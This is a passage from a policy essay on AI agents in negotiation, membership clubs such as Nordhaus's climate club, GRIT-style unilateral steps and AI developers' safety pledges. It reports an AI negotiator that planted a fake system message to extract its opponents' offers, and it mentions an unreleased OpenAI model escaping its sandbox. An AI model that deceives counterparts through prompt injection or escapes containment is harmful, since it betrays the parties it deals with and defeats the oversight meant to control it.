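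Before each negotiation, the overall winner worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away, and kept this reasoning hidden. Another successful agent used prompt injection, planting text that the other AI system mistakes for an instruction. The agent sent its opponents what looked like a system message asking for their opening, middle and final offers, promised that it would not see the answers, and then used them to bargain. This is a serious problem for confidential mediation, since a mediator that falls for the same trick would reveal both sides' secrets.

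The tournament doesn't prove that warmth causes success, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. Each negotiation was also a one-off, while states deal with one another for decades. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

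Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, tested a setting much closer to the buyer-seller example. Five AI models bargained over 600 product listings, each taking both roles against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Each side had a secret price limit and up to ten rounds. For 400 of the listings, some price would benefit both sides, and for the other 200 the right result was no deal. The table shows how much of the available gain each model captured when it reached a deal, averaged over its opponents.

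| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24% | 58% |

When a good deal existed, the models found one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. In the sealed-offer example, the buyer and seller reach only 56% of the worthwhile deals. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models could look up past prices and exchange several offers, and the buyers' limits were often well above the sellers'. The models may also have bluffed less skilfully than the theory assumes, which would help them agree. If so, better bargainers might reach fewer deals. One result in the same paper hints at this: training small models to imitate good bargaining roughly doubled their share of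 the gain but lowered their rate of agreement.

The division of the gain was much less encouraging. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its cost and then made concessions to close the deal, while the others opened at about twice their cost. When no good deal existed, o3 talked some opponents into bad ones. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of such cases. Bergemann and colleagues used models from 2025, so the exact shares are out of date, but a gap between strong and weak bargainers can persist as both improve.

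### Real goods and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents on trades of real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees were given $100 each and told the company's Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy, in interviews lasting less than ten minutes. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without asking the employees for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods in person. Sixty-nine people form 2,346 possible pairs, far more than busy colleagues would explore themselves to sell a used item.

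Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from only one. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants with Opus each made about two more deals than those with Haiku. The median price was $12, and on average Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

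The participants barely noticed the price gap, rating deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also found that instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once it accounted for higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic sells the models it was testing, but the random assignment makes the price gap fairly convincing.

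Other studies have found smaller gaps or different problems. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI agents negotiate the prices of real consumer products. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with evenly matched ones. In one case, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. In a simulated market called *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), losses came from agents' mistakes even though their interests matched their users'.

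People also reach deals with AI agents, though there is less evidence on this. In *PieArena* (2026), students who negotiated with an AI agent as part of a course reached a deal in 92% of 89 sessions in one exercise and 93% of 55 sessions in another, which covered several issues. These rates don't measure who got the better terms.

Making deals easier may also concentrate trade. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which sellers know more than their customers and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. About 50% to 60% of the human sellers took part, while participation among AI agents was generally higher, often close to 100%. But trade among the AI agents was much more concentrated. If most parties deal with the same one or two partners, losing a popular partner does far more damage than losing an average one.

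### Mediation between people

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the best-known test of an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues trained it to mediate between members of small British groups discussing subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants gave their opinions, the system drafted a statement that the group might support, and it revised the draft in response to their criticisms. The study had 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also often moved closer together.

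The result shows that an AI system can summarise a disagreement in a way that people on both sides accept. It provides little evidence about bargaining, because participants did not have to give anything up and had no obvious reason to mislead the mediator. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well AI systems support deliberation.

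There is no well-documented case of two governments using AI agents to negotiate an agreement, or an AI system to mediate one. The nearest commercial use is in procurement, where Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to MIT Sloan. A supplier can find another customer if the price is bad or go to court if the contract is broken, but a government that reveals its true limits to a compromised mediator may have no such remedy.

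### Do many deals make a catastrophe less likely?

Suppose a misunderstanding between any two of five states could start a war, and each of the ten pairs has a 2% chance of this every year. The chance of at least one war in a given year is then 18%. If every pair opens a communication channel that halves its risk, the chance falls to 10%. If one state refuses to take part, the six channels among the others still lower the chance to 13%. Bilateral deals suit this danger because it arises between pairs of states.

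Two-party deals are much weaker against a catastrophe that one actor can cause alone, because the most reckless actor can refuse to deal. If four developers each had a 5% yearly risk of causing a disaster and a fifth had a 30% risk, the yearly chance of a disaster would be 43%. If the four halved their risks by signing all six possible deals among themselves, but the fifth signed none, that chance would fall only to 37%, even though 60% of the possible deals had been signed.

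Most deals also don't cover the most dangerous issue. Easy deals can help if they make an agreement on that issue easier to join, but they can also make joining less attractive. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a general agreement and lose 8 by joining it. If bilateral deals already give it 6 of that 10, joining adds only 4, so it stays out. If the same deals also let it practise inspections on something minor, and this reduces the loss from joining to 3, it joins.

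Unequal agents can discourage rivals from making a deal. A state that cares only about its own gain should accept even a small share of a deal worth 10. But suppose it counts each unit its rival gains as a loss of half a unit. With an equal split, it gets 5 and subtracts 2.5, so it accepts. If it expects the 23% share that buyers got from o3 on average, it gets 2.3 and subtracts 3.85, so it refuses. It will refuse any share below a third. Using the same neutral system on both sides would help, but if most pairs relied on one company's model, a bias or security flaw in it could spoil all their deals at once.

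Deals between two parties can also harm everyone else, and price-fixing is the most familiar example. Suppose two countries agree to admit each other's AI systems without further safety tests. Each gains 3 because its companies save money, and each of three other countries loses 4 because a faulty system can now spread more easily. Together, the five countries lose 6. If all ten pairs sign similar deals, every country gains 12 from its own four deals and loses 24 from the other six. Each pair would still be worse off if it alone cancelled its deal. Easier negotiation would bring about this result sooner.

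Scarce resources cause a similar problem. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that current technical standards for AI agents cover access, payment and identity, but not who gets a resource that many agents want. If two countries quickly agree on who will get the next year's supply of AI chips, a third may have nothing left to bargain for. Negotiators could protect outsiders by publishing the terms and letting outsiders object before a deal takes effect. But if an objection could block the deal, the two parties would again need everyone's consent.

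## Can benefits reserved for members draw parties in?

The safety that an agreement produces gives states little reason to join, because they get it even if they refuse to sign. Members can give them more reason by offering benefits that outsiders don't get. For example, countries that control the supply of AI chips could sell only to states that accept the agreement's rules.

In Barrett's example of five countries, none helps on its own because helping leaves a country 1 worse off. If the helpers also share something worth 2 to each of them and keep it from everyone else, helping leaves a country 1 better off, whatever the others do. When four countries are already helping, the fifth gets 12 by staying out and 13 by joining them.

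### The best size for a club

The theory of benefits reserved for members goes back to *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, a 1965 paper by Buchanan. He worked out the best number of users for goods that fall between private goods, which are best used by one person or family, and purely public goods, which can serve any number.

Essential Scholars (2023) explains Buchanan's reasoning with a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. Suppose a pool costs 100 a year, and each member loses enjoyment worth 1 for every person who belongs. Each member's cost share plus lost enjoyment is 25 with five members, 20 with ten and 25 with twenty, so ten is best. A bigger pool would suit more members, so Buchanan solved for pool size and membership together.

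People join a club only if its benefits are worth more to them than the fee. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Buchanan invented the concept of clubs for a kind of economics in which outside observers can't know people's preferences. A state that joins an AI club likewise shows that it values the benefits more than it minds the burden of the rules, something a negotiator might never learn by asking.

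When states share details of dangerous AI capabilities, new members don't crowd the others, but each is one more place from which the details could leak. The best size for the club's members might therefore be, say, ten states, even if the agreement needs fifteen.

### How three founders can bring in a fourth

Some clubs become more useful as they grow, for example because each member opens its market to the rest. Suppose a party loses 5 by joining and gains 2 for each other member.

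| Other members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

No party joins alone, but once three have joined, the fourth gains 1 by joining, the fifth gains 3, and the rest join too. With ten parties, each ends up with 13.

The three founders each lose 1 until the fourth member arrives. If either all the others follow or none does, founding the club is worthwhile when the chance that they follow is above 7%. The founders can avoid this risk with a minimum-participation clause that requires four members. Unlike the outsider in Barrett's treaty, a party that stays out here gets nothing from the others' cooperation, so it has no reason to hope they will drop the clause.

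Tipping also works in reverse. If one member leaves a club of four, the payoff to each of the other three drops from 1 to −1, and they have a reason to leave too. A club of ten could lose six members before the rest had a reason to leave.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) tested whether a club could solve free-riding in climate treaties. In his simple model without penalties, only groups of two or three identical countries hold together. Ten such countries would split into five pairs and set a carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level.

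Each member of Nordhaus's club keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, using a tax, tradable permits or both. Members also charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff on the carbon in each product, which would affect too little trade to persuade countries to join. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

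In his model, small tariffs benefit the countries that charge them, so members want to carry out the threat. This avoids the weakness of Barrett's treaties, whose members would harm themselves if they stopped cooperating.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tried four target carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. For each combination, he searched by computer for a stable club, one that no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving. With no tariff, no region joined, and a club that started with the countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, collapsed.

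| Target carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

At a target of $25 and with no tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. If the other high-income countries were members and charged a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Most of that improvement comes from tariffs the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and this gain disappears as they join. But if every other region were a member and the tariff were 2%, staying out would still cost the United States about $10 billion in trade losses, more than the $8.2 billion it would lose by joining.

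The $100 target fails because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff penalty stays the same. At moderate tariffs, so many regions refuse to join that the global average carbon price ends up lower than under the $50 target. An AI club with a fixed set of benefits would run the same risk if its rules became much stricter.

Nordhaus offers the model as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal. His tariffs would break current trade law, so he suggests amendments that would permit them and forbid retaliation. In the model, he assumes that no outsider retaliates. He warns that the dangers to the open trading system are serious, and that countries should accept them only if the climate benefits are clearly worth it.

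The model also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage becomes enormous. In the model, climate damage grows in proportion to emissions, so a club with a few regions missing still achieves most of what it could. At the $50 target with a 6% tariff, for example, two regions stay out and the club still gets over 90% of the possible gain. If one outsider can cause the whole disaster, a club missing two parties may achieve very little.

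### What could an AI club offer?

The closest AI counterpart is the International AI Organization proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It would check whether each state enforces agreed minimum safety standards on its own companies. It would certify states, not companies or projects. National regulators would deal with the companies, so states with leading developers would not have to reveal those developers' secrets to foreign inspectors.

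Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. One version of the standards would require states to license training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the companies that carry out large runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small state without its own technical regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would make joining easier.

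Punishing a rule-breaker usually leaves the punisher somewhat worse off, so each state would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues would make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would risk its own access, so states would enforce the restrictions by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so. They report that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of shipping regulation. But they warn that one key state's departure could lead others to leave in turn, as when the fourth member leaves the club in the tipping example. They suggest that a small group might start the scheme and add others over time.

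Rewards can accompany the penalties. Trager and colleagues want the organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technologies and give states broad access to AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues likewise propose offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure alongside a limit on training.

Members can quarrel over how to divide the rewards. In Nordhaus's example, three regions share a surplus of 300 equally, and any two can change the division. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and two regions can overturn any later division in the same way. He therefore excluded payments that divide the surplus from his model, though he would exempt very poor countries from membership obligations. If every party's participation is essential, two members can't reduce the third's share in this way, but the third can hold out for more.

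Each benefit an AI club could offer has a weak point.

| Benefit | How members withhold it | How outsiders might get it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Export licences | Smuggling, or renting chips in a third country |
| Models run on the developer's servers | The developer closes accounts | False identities, stolen weights or downloadable rivals |
| Access to markets | Import rules | Hiding which AI system helped make a product |
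| Safety information | Members tell only one another | Leaks, which nobody can reverse |

### Keeping outsiders away from chips

American export rules show how hard it is to keep chips from outsiders. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies operated. But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a foreign data centre that had bought its chips legally.

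The November 2026 rule on data centres in third countries is meant to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence for any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to such companies. A data centre that already has its chips may also need permission if it later starts serving such companies. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes these to the risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere.

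The rule's threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at half speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations and about 85 years to reach 10²⁷. So the rule can keep outsiders from renting enough computing for the largest training runs, but not for runs that would break the strictest proposed limits.

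Excluding a rival, for example by denying it chips, can draw it into an agreement only if it knows what it could do to get in. A Chinese company can't escape the licence requirement by accepting safety rules, because the requirement depends on where its headquarters are.

An exception for the United Arab Emirates is closer to a club. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that transactions there are exempt from the new licence requirement if they involve only pre-approved entities. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A club might ask for such disclosure in return for chips, although the timing alone doesn't prove that American pressure led to the decision.

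The rule also scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, which would have required chip licences worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights. The Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A state deciding whether to accept costly safety rules in return for chips would have to consider how long the offer would last.

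### Nineteen days without Fable

Developers can cut off access to a model on their own servers much faster than governments can trace chips. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had to disable both models for every customer.

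Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It could shut everyone out within hours, but it couldn't immediately exclude only the people the government wanted kept out. Choosing whom to let in was easier. In late June, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

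The government feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only a narrow method, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government new frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of rating attacks on safeguards.

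The company accepted new commitments as it regained access to its customers, but foreign governments had no terms they could accept to restore their own access. The order affected allies as well as rivals. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access.

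Doubts about access make a club harder to start. In the tipping example, the fourth party pays 5 for benefits worth 6. If it could lose all the benefits after paying, it should join only when its chance of keeping them is above 83%. Members could reassure the fourth party by promising notice, a hearing and a refund, and by agreeing in advance which breaches would end access. The American order offered foreign users none of these assurances.

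### Rivals that can supply themselves

Suppose nine of the ten parties in the tipping example have joined, and the tenth makes its own chips and models. Each other member's contribution is worth only 0.5 to it, so it would gain 4.5 by joining and give up 5, and it stays out. The other nine still get 11 each. A club meant only to increase trade would count that as a success, but for a limit on AI training, the missing party may be the one whose membership matters most.

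China is the obvious country to try to draw in. Access to American models would save its companies only a few months, and they have been ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy. Market access should hold its value better, because a country that makes its own chips still can't supply its own foreign customers. China also can't get trustworthy information on its own about what the United States is doing in its data centres, so the right to inspect them, in return for being inspected, may be the benefit best suited to bringing it in.

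Shutting a country out also gives it a reason to build substitutes. Suppose imported chips would be worth 10 a year to a state, and building its own industry would cost 40. The state will build only if it expects to be shut out for more than four years, and membership will then have little left to offer it. A credible threat of exclusion may therefore have more influence than exclusion itself.

How fast substitutes appear depends on the product. ASML's monopoly should slow the development of substitutes for chips, but models are quicker to copy. The June order gave even friendly countries a reason to develop their own models and, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), exposed the vulnerability of foreign organisations that rely on American software.

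### Members that become dangerous, and outsiders that stay dangerous

If the reward for joining is advanced AI, the club increases the number of actors who could misuse it. Suppose a club gives five more states the same capability as the earlier group of ten actors, who each had a 5% yearly risk of causing a disaster. The rules would have to cut every actor's risk to below 3.4% to keep the overall chance of disaster at 40%. If they cut it only to 4%, the overall chance would rise to 46%.

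Offering the results of AI, such as new medicines, or access to models that stay on the developer's servers would avoid much of this danger. Safety knowledge is harder to share without also sharing capability. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, while others require advanced systems to carry out. They also worry that restricting technology transfer could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". The have-nots would have little reason to trust the club's rules.

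A club also doesn't bind states that stay out, and certification would miss some dangerous projects inside member states. Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder. A state could therefore be certified for regulating its companies well while its armed forces trained a more dangerous system.

Still, withholding chips can weaken an outsider that will never join. In the earlier example with nine careful actors and a reckless one, making the nine perfectly safe lowered the overall risk only from 36% to 30%. If the nine instead formed a club and halved the reckless actor's risk by denying it chips, the overall risk would fall to 22%. This works only while the outsider needs the club's chips, and it does nothing about a dangerous model the outsider has already downloaded.

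## Can one side move first and bring rivals along?

A club works only if its members have something outsiders want. A government or company with nothing to withhold can still go first by accepting a small limit on itself and inviting its rivals to do the same. The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out rules for this strategy during the Cold War and called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction.

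### Osgood's rules

Osgood saw the arms race as a reason for hope. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, that the great powers were geared to respond to each other, according to the news report *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). If one side's new missile reliably led the other to build one, a conciliatory step by one side might lead the other to take one too.

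The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several of the rules from his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Put together with his rule on defence, they tell a country to do the following:

1. Announce each step publicly before taking it, explain that it belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to reply in some form.
2. Begin with steps that carry little risk and that the rival can check.
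3. Carry out each step whether or not the rival has promised anything, and continue for a considerable time even if tension rises elsewhere.
4. Keep enough weapons to deter an attack.
5. Take bigger risks as the rival reciprocates.

Osgood also wanted the steps to vary. They could come from science, trade or law as well as from disarmament, and the rival shouldn't be able to guess the next one before it was announced.

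Suppose a state with twenty large data centres applies these rules to AI. It announces that foreign inspectors may enter one of them from March to August, and invites its rival to open one too. It admits the inspectors in March even if the rival has said nothing. The other nineteen stay closed, so a hostile rival learns little. If the rival opens a data centre, the state offers to open three more. If the rival doesn't, the state still allows inspections through August, then tries something equally small in another area, such as publishing its AI incident reports.

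In a negotiation, each side can wait for the other to concede first. Under GRIT, which Osgood called "more like courtship than marriage", one side can take the first step before the two have agreed on anything.

### What a step reveals

A state can give its rival evidence about its intentions by sending a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to take. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). He defines a trustworthy state as one that prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does, and an untrustworthy state as one that would rather exploit the other side's restraint.

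Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy. It also thinks a trustworthy rival would open a data centre to inspectors 80% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time. Out of 100 possible rivals, 40 would be trustworthy, and 32 of those would open a data centre. Of the 60 untrustworthy ones, 12 would. So if the rival does open one, the chance that it is trustworthy rises to 32 in 44, or about 73%.

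That can be enough to change what the government does. Say matching the step gains it 10 against a trustworthy rival and loses it 10 against an untrustworthy one. If the government thinks there is a 40% chance the rival is trustworthy, it expects to lose 2 by matching. If it thinks the chance is about 73%, it expects to gain about 4.5.

The size of the step matters, as these invented figures show.

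| What the rival does | Trustworthy rivals that would do it | Untrustworthy rivals that would do it | Trust if the rival does it | Trust if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a friendly speech | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| Opens one data centre to inspectors | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| Shuts all its data centres | 10% | 1% | 87% | 38% |

A speech is very weak evidence that a state can be trusted, because almost any state would make one. Shutting down every data centre would be strong evidence, but even most trustworthy states would find it too dangerous. Steps that require a moderate sacrifice are the most useful, since many trustworthy states will take them and most others won't.

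Repeating a step of the same size may not increase trust. If the 12 untrustworthy rivals are patient and will open one data centre every year to appear trustworthy, trust stays at 73% however many times they do it. Only a more demanding step can distinguish them from the trustworthy rivals, which is a good reason for Osgood's rule about widening the steps.

Moving first can also look like weakness. A rival that thinks the first mover is running out of money or losing its nerve may wait for more concessions. Keeping a strong defence makes that interpretation less plausible.

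### Kennedy, Gorbachev and Bush

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too. Clinton St. Quarterly recounts that five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and that summer they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

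The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied the episode in *The Kennedy Experiment*. By autumn the exchange was stalling. West Germany objected, an American election was approaching, and the Soviet Union had begun to offer initiatives of its own, which Washington had to answer to preserve the goodwill. In Etzioni's account, the process was working so well that the American government feared losing control of it.

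But the case is a weak test of GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not heard of the strategy until many years later and said Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The Soviet Union had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, two months before the speech, and the test-ban talks Kennedy announced in it had already been arranged by the governments. Both sides had just been badly frightened and may have been ready to ease tension whoever spoke first. The treaty also left underground testing legal, so neither country had to stop developing its weapons.

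A less famous attempt failed. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, as Osgood would have advised, but Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. His step was public, required sacrifice and was fairly easy to check with seismometers. It failed because the American government wanted to keep testing, whatever it believed about Soviet sincerity.

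The biggest unilateral nuclear cuts came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. He asked the Soviet Union to respond, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. By comparison, negotiating START, the first treaty to cut long-range weapons, had taken nine years.

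The 1991 pledges were quick but included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its side. The circumstances were also unusual. A coup had nearly toppled Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments had reason to want small, portable warheads back in secure storage. By moving first, Bush signaled that the Americans would not exploit a Soviet withdrawal, but Gorbachev probably needed little persuading that withdrawal was wise.

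GRIT has more support from laboratory experiments. In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Svenn Lindskold had volunteers play repeated games against a programme that the experimenters controlled. In these games each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats. Volunteers generally cooperated more when the programme announced its cooperative moves in advance and then made them. Lindskold's 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin* found support for most parts of Osgood's proposal. But the stakes in the games were small, and the volunteers had no generals, voters or allies to satisfy. The experiments are therefore better evidence that announcing a step and then taking it helps than that a rival government will reciprocate.

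### Anthropic opens its doors

Anthropic tried something similar in September 2026, when its chief executive promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the evaluators three jobs: checking that the company follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He wanted governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment. Two later steps in his plan, common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on others from the start.

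This fits GRIT well. The step is public, it leaves Anthropic free to keep developing models, and it makes later promises easier to check, since evaluators inside a company can see whether a pause has happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly responded that his company would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

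Anthropic has started to carry out its promise. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers and office space. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

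Other evaluators get less access and independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could say, for fear of leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic had since become more open.

Funding is another weak point. The first evaluation partner Anthropic announced after Amodei's September pledge was the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying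 the firm that will judge it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, which makes its reports more convincing.

OpenAI had made less progress on its pledge. In mid-October it had not yet presented a plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Both companies promised the White House an external auditor in September, but that is a weaker check than evaluators working inside the company.

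Rivals may learn little about Anthropic's motives from its call for everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A leader that sincerely fears disaster and one that wants to preserve its lead might both make this call. Suppose sincere leaders would make it 80% of the time and self-interested ones 60%. A rival who initially saw a 40% chance that the leader was sincere should then raise that estimate only to 47%. Letting in evaluators who can publish embarrassing findings is better evidence than an essay, because a company with something to hide has more to lose by it.

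Rivals may also match a step without trusting anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" requires only that rivals want to hire the same engineers. It should work best for practices that job candidates notice and can compare, and poorly on rivals that hire from a different labour market, such as Chinese laboratories.

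### Pausing alone

Promises to pause are harder to keep than promises to admit evaluators. Anthropic's safety policy used to require it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 a new version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

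The old pledge went against Osgood's advice to start small. It committed the company to taking one very large step, alone, at the worst possible moment. Dropping it openly before a crisis did less damage than breaking it during one. Still, if trustworthy companies keep such a pledge 80% of the time and others 20%, an observer who sees a company abandon one should cut their trust in it from 40% to 14%. The new condition also makes a future pause less informative, since a company with a long lead gives up little by stopping.

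*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals kept to comparable standards. The August pause reveals little about OpenAI's intentions, because a company that pauses after an accident may simply be repairing the damage.

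On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no accident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its security wasn't good enough by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the meantime. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continued, which makes up for part of the lost time.

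Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and its new products came out on time. But the prospectus also supports Anthropic, because a false statement there carries legal risk. Tech Trenches concludes that the company probably did move something.

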